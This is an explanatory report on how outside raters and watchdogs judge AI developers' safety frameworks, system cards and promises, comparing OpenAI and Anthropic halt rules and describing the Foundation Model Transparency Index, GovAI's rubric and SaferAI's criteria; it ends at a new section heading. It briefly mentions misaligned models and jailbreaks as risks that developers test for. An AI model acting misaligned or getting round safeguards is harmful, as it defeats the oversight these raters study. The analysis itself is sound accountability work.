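# How Watchdog Groups and Independent Researchers Rate AI Developers from What They Publish

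## What AI developers publish and who reads it for others

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish test results, safety policies, rules for users and promises to governments. Until 2025 they did so almost entirely by choice. A disclosure is any information that a developer makes public about its models, practices or plans. Few people read these disclosures side by side, and most of those who do belong to nonprofits or university teams, or work alone. An intermediary is a person or group outside a developer that reads its disclosures and reports a judgment to others. Intermediaries include raters, which give scores or grades, and watchdogs, which look for broken promises or breaches of law and publicise them.

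A single question is enough to show why anyone would want such help.

### Which developer has the firmer rule for halting a dangerous model?

The safety framework is the obvious place to look when assessing a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. This policy sets out how the developer will find, measure and limit severe risks from its models. It usually contains thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which the developer must respond in a stated way.

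OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if, for instance, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. If a model reaches Critical in any field, OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. However, OpenAI may relax its own safeguards if another developer releases a model past one of these thresholds without comparable protection, provided that doing so adds no meaningful risk overall, that OpenAI acknowledges it publicly, and that it stays more careful than the other developer.

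In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors and involve a "highly capable" model. This is, roughly, one that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or one that has helped to double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs. The policy requires no delay in a close race against a careless rival, though Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" one.

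On these two documents OpenAI has the firmer rule, and it isn't close. Further reading muddies the picture.

A reader in a hurry might turn to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve safety frameworks by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR listed both companies among the eight with conditions for halting development, but it used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic rewrote in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opens with a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and that commitment did not depend on what other companies did. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the old rule as a commitment to pause if the company could not put the required protections in place in time. Semafor's *Anthropic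 eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive defended dropping the rule because unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. Eleven days later, it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It had also put its largest planned run on hold and was holding many Astra workloads until they could meet new security rules. Some Astra training and testing already met those rules and was not stopped.

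In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the rewriting as still in progress in mid-August, and on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared Astra the company's first model at that level. If asked whether it halted further development, OpenAI can reply that it had by then specified what Critical requires, so the halt had served its purpose. A critic can reply that OpenAI was writing the standard when it already had the model.

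Anthropic, which has the looser rule, clarified in April that it remained free to pause development whenever it saw fit (Anthropic, 2026). On 30 November it too paused, stopping the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Its chief executive announced this in an essay, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) has a section on the company's voluntary actions. Pausing release does not mean pausing development. To learn whether Anthropic thinks it already has a "highly capable" model, the reader needs its *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026), which discusses one danger, misaligned models in high-stakes settings, from page 17 to at least page 83.

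This covers nine documents from two companies, with the system cards and legal paperwork still unread. OpenAI probably still leads on paper, since its halt doesn't depend on anyone else's behaviour, but its lead is smaller than it looked. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch complains that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a required level of assurance, so the framework is "not much of a commitment" in substance. A reader who cares more about conduct than wording could reasonably consider the two companies tied.

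### Facts, intentions and promises

Part of the trouble is that these documents mix statements of fact, intentions and promises, and a company can be accused of breaking its word only if it made a promise. OpenAI stated an intention when it said it expected to update its framework in time.

A system card, also called a model card, is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. The developer's own staff write it, normally to accompany a release. It consists mainly of facts that the developer selected and that outsiders often cannot observe. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that almost all leading developers report results on capability tests, but that results on responsible AI tests remain sparse. System cards also contain the developer's judgments. In those for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Anthropic noted that it was getting harder to rule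 out that a model had crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research, and that ruling this out took more subjective judgment than it would like. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which are similar to system cards, every three to six months. They cover the company's released models together, along with some that it uses only internally, and have to explain whether the benefits justify the risks.

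Safety frameworks mix intentions with promises, sometimes in neighbouring columns of one table. Developers write the frameworks, and their leadership or boards approve them. All twelve that METR compared include protections for models in use, some form of oversight and a provision for updating the policy, but only nine include capability thresholds. Anthropic is unusually open about which statements bind it. It separates its plans as a company from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" on its own, and it keeps a roadmap of public goals that it says are not hard commitments. A non-binding goal can still be easy to check. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks, ways around a model's safeguards, at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined, by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*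 (2026) records the goal as completed in October, based on the company's own assessment.

A usage policy sets out what a developer's customers may not do with its model. It primarily binds users, and commits the company only indirectly, to enforcing the rules. Usage policies matter to anyone comparing safety frameworks because developers can move a risk from one document to another. In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and left it to other rules, including a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying. Someone who read only the framework could wrongly conclude that OpenAI had stopped addressing persuasion.

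Voluntary commitments are promises that companies make to someone else, usually a government, and the companies rarely decide the wording alone. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, for example, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks. That is a definite promise, but there is no penalty for breaking it.

Developers write legally required reports themselves, but a law sets the topics and can require the developer to do what the report says. California's SB 53, for example, has required large developers since January 2026 to publish a safety framework and follow it. Companies have responded by writing more documents. OpenAI (2026) issued a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to cover Californian and European requirements, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Anthropic also handles its legal duties separately from its scaling policy, which uses "catastrophic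 risk" in its ordinary sense, while the law defines the term with specific cut-offs. Readers therefore need to know which document a promise appears in to tell whether the law requires the developer to keep it.

### Four things a rater might judge

A rater might ask whether information is public, what a policy promises, whether the company kept the promise, or whether the model is safe. A company can easily do well on some of these questions and poorly on others.

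A hypothetical developer, Larkspur, publishes a two-hundred-page system card with every model, lists its sources of training data and reports unfavorable test results. Its safety framework contains one sentence about biological weapons: if a model turns out to be able to help build one, Larkspur "will consider appropriate safeguards". When a model does turn out to have this ability, the managers meet, consider safeguards, decide against them and release the model. The policy is worthless and the model is dangerous. A rater of transparency should still put Larkspur near the top because its disclosure is excellent, and a watchdog looking for broken promises would find none because Larkspur did consider safeguards.

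Counting broken promises is a poor way to compare companies, because it favours those that promised little. It can also penalise a company for a harmless lapse. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days later than its policy allowed, which is how outsiders learned of the delay. It judged that this and a few similar lapses posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. If that judgment was right, Anthropic broke a promise without making anyone less safe.

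Each judgment also needs different evidence. Anyone with patience can check whether a document is public. Determining what a policy promises requires reading it and some argument about its wording, as the comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic showed. Whether a company kept its promise depends on events inside the company, so outsiders must largely rely on the company's own account. For example, readers can't verify OpenAI's estimate that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Documents are even weaker evidence of whether a model is safe. Someone has to test the model, and the tests may miss problems.

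### What a group without legal powers can do

Raters and watchdogs often describe their purpose as accountability. The standard definition comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. He defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens does not count transparency alone as accountability, since a company can publish everything it knows without any particular forum examining it.

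A group without legal powers can do some of what is needed to hold a developer accountable. It can ask questions, but it cannot compel an answer or create an obligation for the developer to explain itself. It is strongest at passing judgment, which takes only expertise and time. Imposing consequences is harder. Bovens counts informal consequences such as bad publicity, which an outside group can produce. The group can also take its findings to a regulator, legislator or large customer with more leverage.

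A developer can take on that obligation voluntarily, since Bovens allows for self-imposed duties. Anthropic has partly done so through external review of its risk reports. The reviewer sees a nearly complete text, has 30 days to comment, and may publish criticism of the report and of Anthropic's conduct if it reveals no confidential information. However, Anthropic chooses the reviewer, with the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. The policy requires a review only if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information readers need to judge its conclusions. OpenAI makes a weaker commitment, to outside testing where it thinks a release warrants it and "when available and feasible".

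In *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (2017), the political scientists Kenneth Abbott, David Levi-Faur and Duncan Snidal added a third party to the usual model of regulation, which has only a rule-maker and a target. This intermediary, such as an auditor or a certification body, supplies expertise, monitors the target, or gives the public a reason to trust it. They also warned of capture, in which the intermediary comes to serve the target's interests. AI doesn't fit this model neatly, because with a voluntary safety framework the target writes its own rules. A rater therefore has to judge the rules as well as the developer's conduct, usually with no regulator to act on the result. Capture is also a risk, since a group that depends on a developer for access or money has a reason to judge it leniently. Anthropic's criteria for reviewers exclude organisations with a financial stake in the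 company.

The main intermediaries in this field are few enough to list:

- The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the work of university researchers, scores developers on indicators, each a single question about what they make public.
- GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, is a research nonprofit whose staff proposed a rubric for safety frameworks, that is, written rules for what earns each score.
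- SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how well companies manage risk.
- The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asks a panel of experts to grade companies for its AI Safety Index.
- Several academic teams and independent trackers compare what companies promised at the White House and in Seoul with what they later did.
- The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, looks for broken promises and unannounced changes to company policies.
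- AI Lab Watch is the project of one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, who reads developers' safety claims closely and criticises them.
- METR compares safety frameworks, tests models itself, and reviews some developers' risk assessments with access to material that the public does not see.

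## How the Foundation Model Transparency Index counts what is public

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only whether information is public, one of the four things a rater might judge. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, that people can use to build many different products. Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton have published the index three times since October 2023. They use each company's public record to answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and the company's score is the number of yes answers.

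The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Some companies did become more open and then less so, but much of the rise and fall came from changes in how the team collected information, what it asked and which companies it scored.

### From a question to a score

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) lists 100 indicators, each with a definition, notes on what earns the point and an example of a good answer. Of these, 34 are upstream indicators, which concern what goes into a model: training data, the people paid to produce it, computing power, energy and money. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its size, abilities, risks and safeguards. The remaining 36 are downstream and cover what happens once people use the model, from the number of users to the enforcement of usage policies and the protection of whistleblowers.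 One indicator is whether the developer discloses its risk thresholds. Seven of 13 companies earned that point in 2025, but a company with recklessly high thresholds could have earned it too, because the point depends only on disclosure.

Next the team chooses companies. In April 2025 it wrote to 23, and seven agreed to take part: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. It added six it considered too important to leave out, Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia declined and got no score, although Microsoft had taken part the year before. One company said it didn't see itself as an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy. The team judges each company by a single flagship model. Participants choose theirs in consultation with the team, so they have some room to pick a model they have been unusually open about.

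A participating company then has four weeks, or up to six on request, to write a report that addresses all 100 indicators. The company may include facts it has never published, since the report will make them public. For the six companies that sent nothing, the team wrote the reports itself from their websites, code repositories, technical papers and regulatory filings. An AI agent ran the same search in parallel, and the team checked what it found.

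Two researchers score every answer independently. In 2025 they agreed on 89% of the 1,300 decisions and discussed the rest. The companies then see their draft scores and can contest them. On average, they corrected, clarified or expanded their answers on 19 indicators, and their scores rose by almost ten points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points. The team then publishes each company's answers with the scores and the reasons for them, so anyone can check a score.

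For example, one indicator measures whether a developer discloses the training compute, or amount of calculation, used in a model's final training run. In 2025, only IBM and Writer, an American company that sells models to businesses, earned the point. Google declined to give a number, arguing that such figures "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach" and might help attackers reverse-engineer its models. It scored zero, the same as if it had left the answer blank, because the index gives no credit for explaining a refusal.

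The index awards a point for disclosing a figure, whether or not the figure is correct. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reproduces Writer's disclosure that an earlier model used 1,024 Nvidia chips for 74 days, or 910,000 chip-hours, and a total of 8.2 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. But that many chips running for that many days would take about 1.8 million chip-hours, twice the stated total. Perhaps half the chips sat idle or someone made a mistake, but a rater scoring transparency doesn't need to resolve the discrepancy.

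Scoring takes judgment, so the scorers' interests matter. Kevin Klyman, the second author of the 2025 edition, took a job at Google in October 2025, two months before publication. Wan and colleagues disclose this on the first page and state that the team had finalised all scores by then, that Klyman had no further part in the project, and that Rishi Bommasani, one of its leaders, independently reviewed Klyman's contributions. This deals with the period after Klyman joined Google, but people usually discuss a job before they start it. Google's score fell from 47 to 41, which gives little cause for suspicion. The Stanford institute that houses the index also has partnerships with Google and with IBM, which came first in the index. The team says these ties had no effect on the scoring, and readers can check each of IBM's 95 points.

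### Three editions

In October 2023, ten companies averaged 37 points on the index, with Amazon lowest at 12 and Meta highest at 54. In May 2024, fourteen developers averaged 58. Adept, a start-up, scored 33, while the collaboration of BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow scored 85 for StarCoder, an open model that writes computer code. In December 2025, thirteen companies averaged 40.69. Midjourney and xAI tied for last with 14, and IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history.

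Nine companies appear in both of the last two editions, and six of them in all three.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Wrote its own report in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | Yes |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | Yes |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | No |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Yes |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | Yes |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Yes |
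| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | No |

AI21 Labs' score rose the most, by 50 points in seven months, and Mistral's fell the most. Meta and OpenAI ranked highest among the six long-standing companies in 2023 and lowest among them in 2025.

The latest edition is from December 2025, so its scores describe models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which the companies have long since replaced. Wan and colleagues expected a 2026 edition to show more openness about training data, because European law now requires developers to publish a summary of it.

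The index is most useful for showing what nearly all companies keep private. In 2025, eight of the 13 companies scored nothing on the basic properties of their training data, such as its size and mix of languages. Twelve published the results of tests of their model's abilities, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published those results when the model came out. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the questions used to test the model, so readers cannot tell how much of a good result comes from memorization. *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, 2025) reports that no developer disclosed significant information about the effects of its flagship model, such as the number of users, and in 2025 there were still no detailed figures from any company on how much people used its model. Gaps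 this widespread would show up whichever companies the team picked and whoever wrote the reports, but the average scores depend much more on those choices.

### What the companies' own reports added in 2024

For the first edition, the researchers searched the internet for what companies had already published. For the second, they kept the same 100 indicators but asked 19 developers to write reports, and 14 did. Bommasani and colleagues found that these developers disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which raised the average score by 14.2 points. Without it, the 2024 average would have been about 44, still seven points above 2023. Some of those seven points may reflect greater openness between the two editions. Others may come from changes in which companies and models were scored, or from documents the researchers missed the first time and the companies later pointed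 out.

Some of the new information was substantial. Six companies disclosed something new about how much computing their models had used, and four about energy. AI21 Labs and Writer revealed the carbon emissions from building their models, and AI21 Labs published its first model card for the model being assessed. Companies' share of the available points on the compute indicators rose from 17% to 51%. Other gains required companies to reveal less. The largest share of new information concerned the human labour behind training data, mainly because several companies explained that they had used no outside labour. OpenAI only clarified that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was inaccurate.

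The index caused some of this disclosure, in the narrow sense that the companies wrote these reports because the team asked for them. AI21 Labs, for example, would have been very unlikely to answer a hundred questions about itself that spring without being asked. The process had a similar but smaller effect in 2025, when it led some companies to describe for the first time how they protect their models from theft. By the end, eight of the 13 companies had described these protections.

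It is much less clear that the ranking shamed any developers into openness. Some told the team that they took part because their customers wanted to know more about their products. If so, the index gave them a convenient way to meet a demand that already existed. Bommasani and colleagues call it notoriously difficult to establish why companies change their behaviour, and say only that the index "likely contributes" to the improvement.

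They offer one relevant comparison, with research on face recognition. That research found that companies whose systems did badly in a public audit made large improvements within a year, while systems left out of the first audit still had large flaws. If the transparency index worked the same way, developers with a score from 2023 should have been well ahead of newcomers in 2024, but they were ahead by only one point. The comparison is rough, since four of the six newcomers had released their models openly and such developers tend to score higher. Still, it suggests that the request for a report was the main reason developers disclosed more, and that an earlier public score added little.

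If so, the effect lasts only as long as companies cooperate. Stanford CRFM, the centre that runs the project, says on its results page (*The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025) that 74% of the companies its team contacted in 2024 sent a report, compared with 30% in 2025.

### How much of the 2025 fall is real

Wan and colleagues write in their abstract that the progress of 2024 "has deteriorated". Stanford University (2025) was more careful in its announcement and asked readers to keep the change of criteria in mind when comparing the averages. The criteria were one of three things that changed at once, and they may not have mattered most.

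Turnover among the companies had the largest visible effect on the average score. The nine companies in the table averaged 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a fall of six points, whereas the published average fell by 17. The other 11 points came from companies joining and leaving. The five developers that dropped out had averaged about 63, and the four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged under 22. Adding four secretive companies to the index gives the public useful information, but the resulting drop in the average doesn't mean that any company became more secretive.

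The indicators changed too, and only nine of the 100 stayed the same. Another 55 were new, and the team made the rest by rewriting, splitting or merging old ones. Many became stricter. For example, a developer could once earn a point with any clear description of several things its model could do, even one as vague as "text generation". It now has to list the abilities that it deliberately trained for in the last stage of development. A few indicators became easier to meet. Developers need to name only their five largest sources of each kind of data, and one that rents its computers can earn the energy point by disclosing that it lacks the figure and naming the company that has it. Measuring how the new indicators affected the total would require scoring the same disclosures on both sets, since the nine shared indicators are too few to show the effect.

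The third change was in who wrote the reports. All nine companies in the table wrote their own in 2024. In 2025 Anthropic and Mistral did not, so the team prepared theirs. Across the whole 2025 edition, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and companies that left it to the team averaged 25. This is partly because a company can include unpublished facts in its own report, such as an internal organisation chart, that the team could not find by searching. On 59% of the upstream indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports scored at all.

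But companies that decline to write reports may also be more secretive in general. Wan and colleagues tested this with six indicators on things that are public by nature, such as whether anyone can download the model and whether its terms of use are online. A company's own report should give it no advantage on these. Companies that had written reports scored 4.6 out of six, and the others 3.5. So the companies without reports do seem more secretive, but they scored about three-quarters as high as the rest on these indicators and less than half as high overall. Writing a report therefore seems to explain a sizeable part of the overall gap, though six indicators are weak evidence of how much.

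Anthropic's score of 46 is therefore probably too low relative to companies that filled in the form. It is uncertain by how much, because Anthropic discussed its draft scores extensively with the team. On 27 indicators it answered that the information was proprietary. Its lead over OpenAI looks safe, since OpenAI scored 11 points less despite the advantage of writing its own report. Anthropic earned every point that OpenAI did except two, one about rewards for finding flaws and one about deleting users' data.

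Excluding Anthropic and Mistral, the seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years averaged 56 in 2024 and 54 in 2025, a small drop given that the questions were mostly harder. Some companies' scores changed much more, with IBM and Writer gaining a combined 47 points and Meta and OpenAI losing a combined 43.

Some of those losses reflect real withdrawals of information, which readers can verify by comparing the old and new answers. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that training its model had taken 6 × 10²³ operations and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, and it estimated the carbon emissions. In 2025 it gave none of these figures and wrote instead that its computing suppliers had sustainability programmes. It also stopped disclosing how much data it had trained on. OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider, previously disclosed as Microsoft Azure. OpenAI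 had also once described in some detail how reviewers and automated systems caught people who broke its usage policy, warned them and in severe cases banned them. The o3 system card had little on this beyond a remark that the model can refuse to make certain images. Meta had disclosed the type and number of chips behind Llama 2, but for Llama 4 it disclosed only the type and published no technical report.

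Each of these companies declined to publish information about a new model that it had published about an old one, though none withdrew its earlier disclosures. Mistral is harder to classify because anyone could download its 2024 flagship model but not its 2025 one. It lost all 15 of its upstream points. This was probably both a loss of transparency and a change of business.

The 17-point fall is therefore poor evidence that the industry as a whole became more secretive in 2025. But the individual withdrawals strongly suggest that several companies did, including AI21 Labs, which still came third.

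### EleutherAI's objections

The sharpest criticism of the index came in 2023 from people who build open models. EleutherAI, a research group that releases its models and data for anyone to use, published a long critique by Nathan Lambert and three co-authors. Its main example was BLOOM-Z, an open model from an international research collaboration, which the index had listed under Hugging Face's name. The critics acknowledged that they had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that had, so they were hardly neutral, but most of their complaints are specific enough to check.

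EleutherAI alleged that the index had made plain mistakes in scoring BLOOM-Z. The index had marked the model as not disclosing who owned the computers it was trained on, although the documentation linked to a research paper that named the owner. It had also denied the model points for details of its data, although the model card linked to extensive documentation. EleutherAI rescored BLOOM-Z and gave it 85, compared with the index's 53.

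The index's later results give this complaint some support. When the developers of StarCoder, a similar open project, wrote their own answers in 2024, they also scored 85. Bommasani and colleagues gave the risk of missing information as one reason for asking companies to write reports. In 2025, when the AI agent repeated the team's searches for the six companies without reports, it found additional material on an average of 13 indicators per company. The agent also missed material on eight indicators per company and returned some that was irrelevant, but a careful human search evidently still misses a lot. Self-written reports largely solve this problem, but only for the companies that submit them.

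EleutherAI's broader objection was that the index measured how well a company documents a commercial product. OpenAI had revealed almost nothing about how it built GPT-4, yet it earned half the points for the model's basic properties and training methods. The critics argued that an index designed for scientists would have given it zero. BLOOM-Z lost points on more than ten questions that did not apply to it, such as what share of its uses fell in each sector of the economy. A research project whose model anyone can download can't know that without monitoring its users.

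In correspondence that EleutherAI quotes, the index's authors replied that they would award a developer points for disclosing that it did not store or sell user data. EleutherAI thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to deny in advance everything that someone might ask about. The authors also pointed out that releasing a model's weights, the numbers others need to run it themselves, earned points on six indicators. EleutherAI answered that GPT-4, whose weights are secret, had earned five of the six. In the 2024 edition, Bommasani and colleagues conceded part of the case. Several companies had asked them to mark some indicators as not applicable, but the yes-or-no scoring did not allow it.

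The 2025 indicators meet some of these objections. A company now has to publish the code and prompts to earn a point for a test that outsiders can repeat. OpenAI's o3 scored zero on basic information about the model, the score EleutherAI would have wanted for GPT-4. The rule for companies that rent their computers addresses another EleutherAI complaint, that small developers often cannot learn how much energy they used. Lambert himself was one of three outside experts who reviewed the new indicators. Wan and colleagues also describe the index as a measure of companies and leave out academic and nonprofit developers. This largely accepts EleutherAI's view of what the index measures, and it avoids scoring research projects on criteria that were never designed for them.

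Publishing a model's weights directly earns a company one point on the index, the same as publishing a change log. DeepSeek published its weights and scored 32, below Anthropic and OpenAI, which did not. DeepSeek lost most of its points for information it did not disclose, and scored nothing on monitoring its model after release or on how much people use it. A company choosing a supplier might care about those omissions. For a scientist who wants to study a model's inner workings, the weights are more useful than many usage policies, but the total cannot reflect that because it counts every indicator equally.

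EleutherAI also predicted that the index would become a "pay-to-win game", in which large companies would hire people to write paperwork and small ones would fall behind. The 2025 edition offers a partial test. IBM, a large company, modelled almost every answer on the team's examples, as one would expect of a company trying to raise its score. But its answers also gave substantive information. IBM put the cost of its model at $10 million and was the only company to name the sources of its licensed data. Writer and AI21 Labs, both start-ups, had the next-highest scores after IBM. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which could all afford to hire people for the paperwork, scored between 31 and 46.

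## How GovAI and SaferAI grade safety frameworks

Judging the commitments in a safety framework is harder than checking whether a company has published one. METR has described the frameworks, and GovAI has designed a rubric for grading them. SaferAI has scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, and the highest score was 34%.

### What METR's comparison leaves unjudged

In the December 2025 version of its comparison, METR sorts the contents of twelve frameworks under nine headings. Three are about measuring danger: capability thresholds, how hard a company tries to draw out a model's full abilities in tests, and when it runs those tests. Two cover protecting the model's weights from theft and preventing misuse of a released model. Two more cover the conditions for halting a release and for halting development, and the last two cover oversight and updates. Under each heading, METR lists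 the companies whose frameworks address the topic and quotes the relevant passages.

The passages are the most useful part because readers can compare their wording. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. A model reaches the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background to create or obtain such weapons and deploy them. On the wording alone, a model that could help a novice to make a weapon but not to use it might cross OpenAI's threshold and not Anthropic's.

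METR also lists the dangers each framework covers. Google DeepMind's list includes weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment. Meta covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, has a different sort of framework, which covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code.

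METR describes current practice but doesn't rank the thresholds or assess whether any of them is low enough. All twelve companies appear under its heading for oversight, but readers have to judge from the passages whose oversight is good.

### GovAI's rubric

In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed a way to grade these frameworks when only four companies had published one. They thought regulators might one day have to judge them, and that outsiders should start practising.

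The rubric has seven criteria in three groups. The first two, credibility and robustness, concern effectiveness. Credibility is how likely the framework is to keep risks acceptable if the company follows it, and robustness is how well the framework would cope with unforeseen dangers and failed safeguards. The next three concern adherence: whether the company can do what it promises, whether its staff will comply, and whether the people in charge of the framework have enough power and resources. The last two, transparency and external scrutiny, concern what outsiders can see and check.

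These criteria have 21 indicators in total. The three for credibility are a clear causal account of how the framework would keep risks down, empirical evidence for that account, and agreement among experts. If a company promises to test its models for dangerous abilities every six months, a grader would look for a reason to think that no such ability could appear between tests, then for measurements of how fast abilities grow, and then for the opinion of specialists. Alaga and colleagues treat expert opinion as weaker than empirical evidence because experts may be biased. The four indicators for robustness are safety margins, overlapping safeguards, stress tests of the framework itself, and regular revision.

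Each framework gets a grade on each criterion, from A, the "gold standard", to F, "substandard". The grade depends on how fully the framework meets the criterion, how much room it leaves for improvement, and whether the company's effort matches the stakes. Alaga and colleagues meant credibility to be judged independently of what other companies do. They accept that the ideal framework might forbid training any frontier model until someone can formally verify that it is safe. In that case, a company could adopt every current best practice and still deserve a poor grade.

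GovAI's "A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks" suggests three ways of grading. Outside researchers could fill in a survey, which keeps the graders independent. A Delphi study adds a workshop where graders explain their reasons and may then change their grades. An audit gives a third party access to confidential documents and key staff. The choice of method matters most for grading adherence, because outsiders surveyed can find out what a company has promised its safety staff but can hardly tell whether managers listen to them.

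The paper also lists six weaknesses. The criteria don't tell a company what to write instead, and they probably leave things out. Many are hard to measure objectively, and few people have the expertise to grade credibly. The six grades may be hard to tell apart. The rubric also has no weights, although the criteria are unlikely to be equally important, so graders can't use it to decide whether a framework with an A for transparency and an F for credibility is better than one with two Cs. Alaga and colleagues graded no companies themselves. Their rubric is a good list of things to consider, but two careful people could use it to give the same framework different grades.

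### SaferAI's 65 criteria

SaferAI tried to remove some of that freedom. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue that broad criteria don't specify which practices would satisfy them. They instead use 65 narrow criteria to score the same twelve companies that METR compared.

This is SaferAI's second rating system. The first, from 2024, gave grades out of five. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a post introducing it, reported that every company was far from four, the grade for "strong" risk management. That system considered any public document, including system cards and research papers. The new one, first released in July 2025 according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), covers only the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues reason that a framework is a continuing commitment, whereas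 a research paper may describe something a company did once and dropped. They also wanted to avoid rewarding large companies for publishing more.

The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification covers the known dangers a company tracks, its search for unknown ones, and its account of how each could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company accepts and how it turns that into thresholds.
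- Risk treatment covers the safeguards, and the checks that they keep working.
- Risk governance covers who decides, who can challenge the decision, and who hears about it.

Within a dimension, each criterion carries a weight that reflects how important the researchers think it is.

The second dimension is based on a chain of reasoning used throughout the system. A company first states how much risk it will accept. It then chooses a measure of the danger, such as a model's score on a hacking test, and a measure of its protection, such as the share of jailbreak attempts that succeed. It sets a level for each, so that when the danger reaches one level, the protection must reach the other. It explains why these levels keep the remaining risk below the limit it stated. If it cannot provide the protection, it stops.

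Scores on each criterion can be 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. Zero means the framework doesn't mention the subject, 10% means it only acknowledges it, 50% means it gives decent information with important gaps, and 100% means it meets the highest possible standard. The steps are smaller at the ends because the researchers wanted to distinguish a company that ignores a subject from one that mentions it.

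A company that says it "may consider" a measure scores lower than one that says it "will" take it. Stelling and colleagues argue that a framework should let staff, regulators and the public examine a company's plans before a danger arises, which is difficult if the company hasn't committed to any. SaferAI lowered Google DeepMind's score for monitoring safeguards after the company changed a statement that it will update its safety arguments to say that it "may" do so "if deemed necessary". On some criteria, a company can offset noncommittal language by letting outside auditors check what it does. Larkspur, the imaginary developer that promised only to "consider appropriate safeguards", would score very badly here despite its near-perfect transparency.

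Two researchers gave the first scores, one for risk identification, analysis and treatment and the other for governance. Two others reviewed all the scores for consistency between companies and for sound reasoning. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, SaferAI published the score, the passages behind it, the reasoning and a suggestion for improvement, over 100,000 words in all. This is more explanation than most raters give, but SaferAI's review is a weaker check than the transparency index's. SaferAI's reviewers started from a colleague's score, while the index's two scorers worked independently and reported how often they agreed.

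### How a sentence about deaths becomes a score

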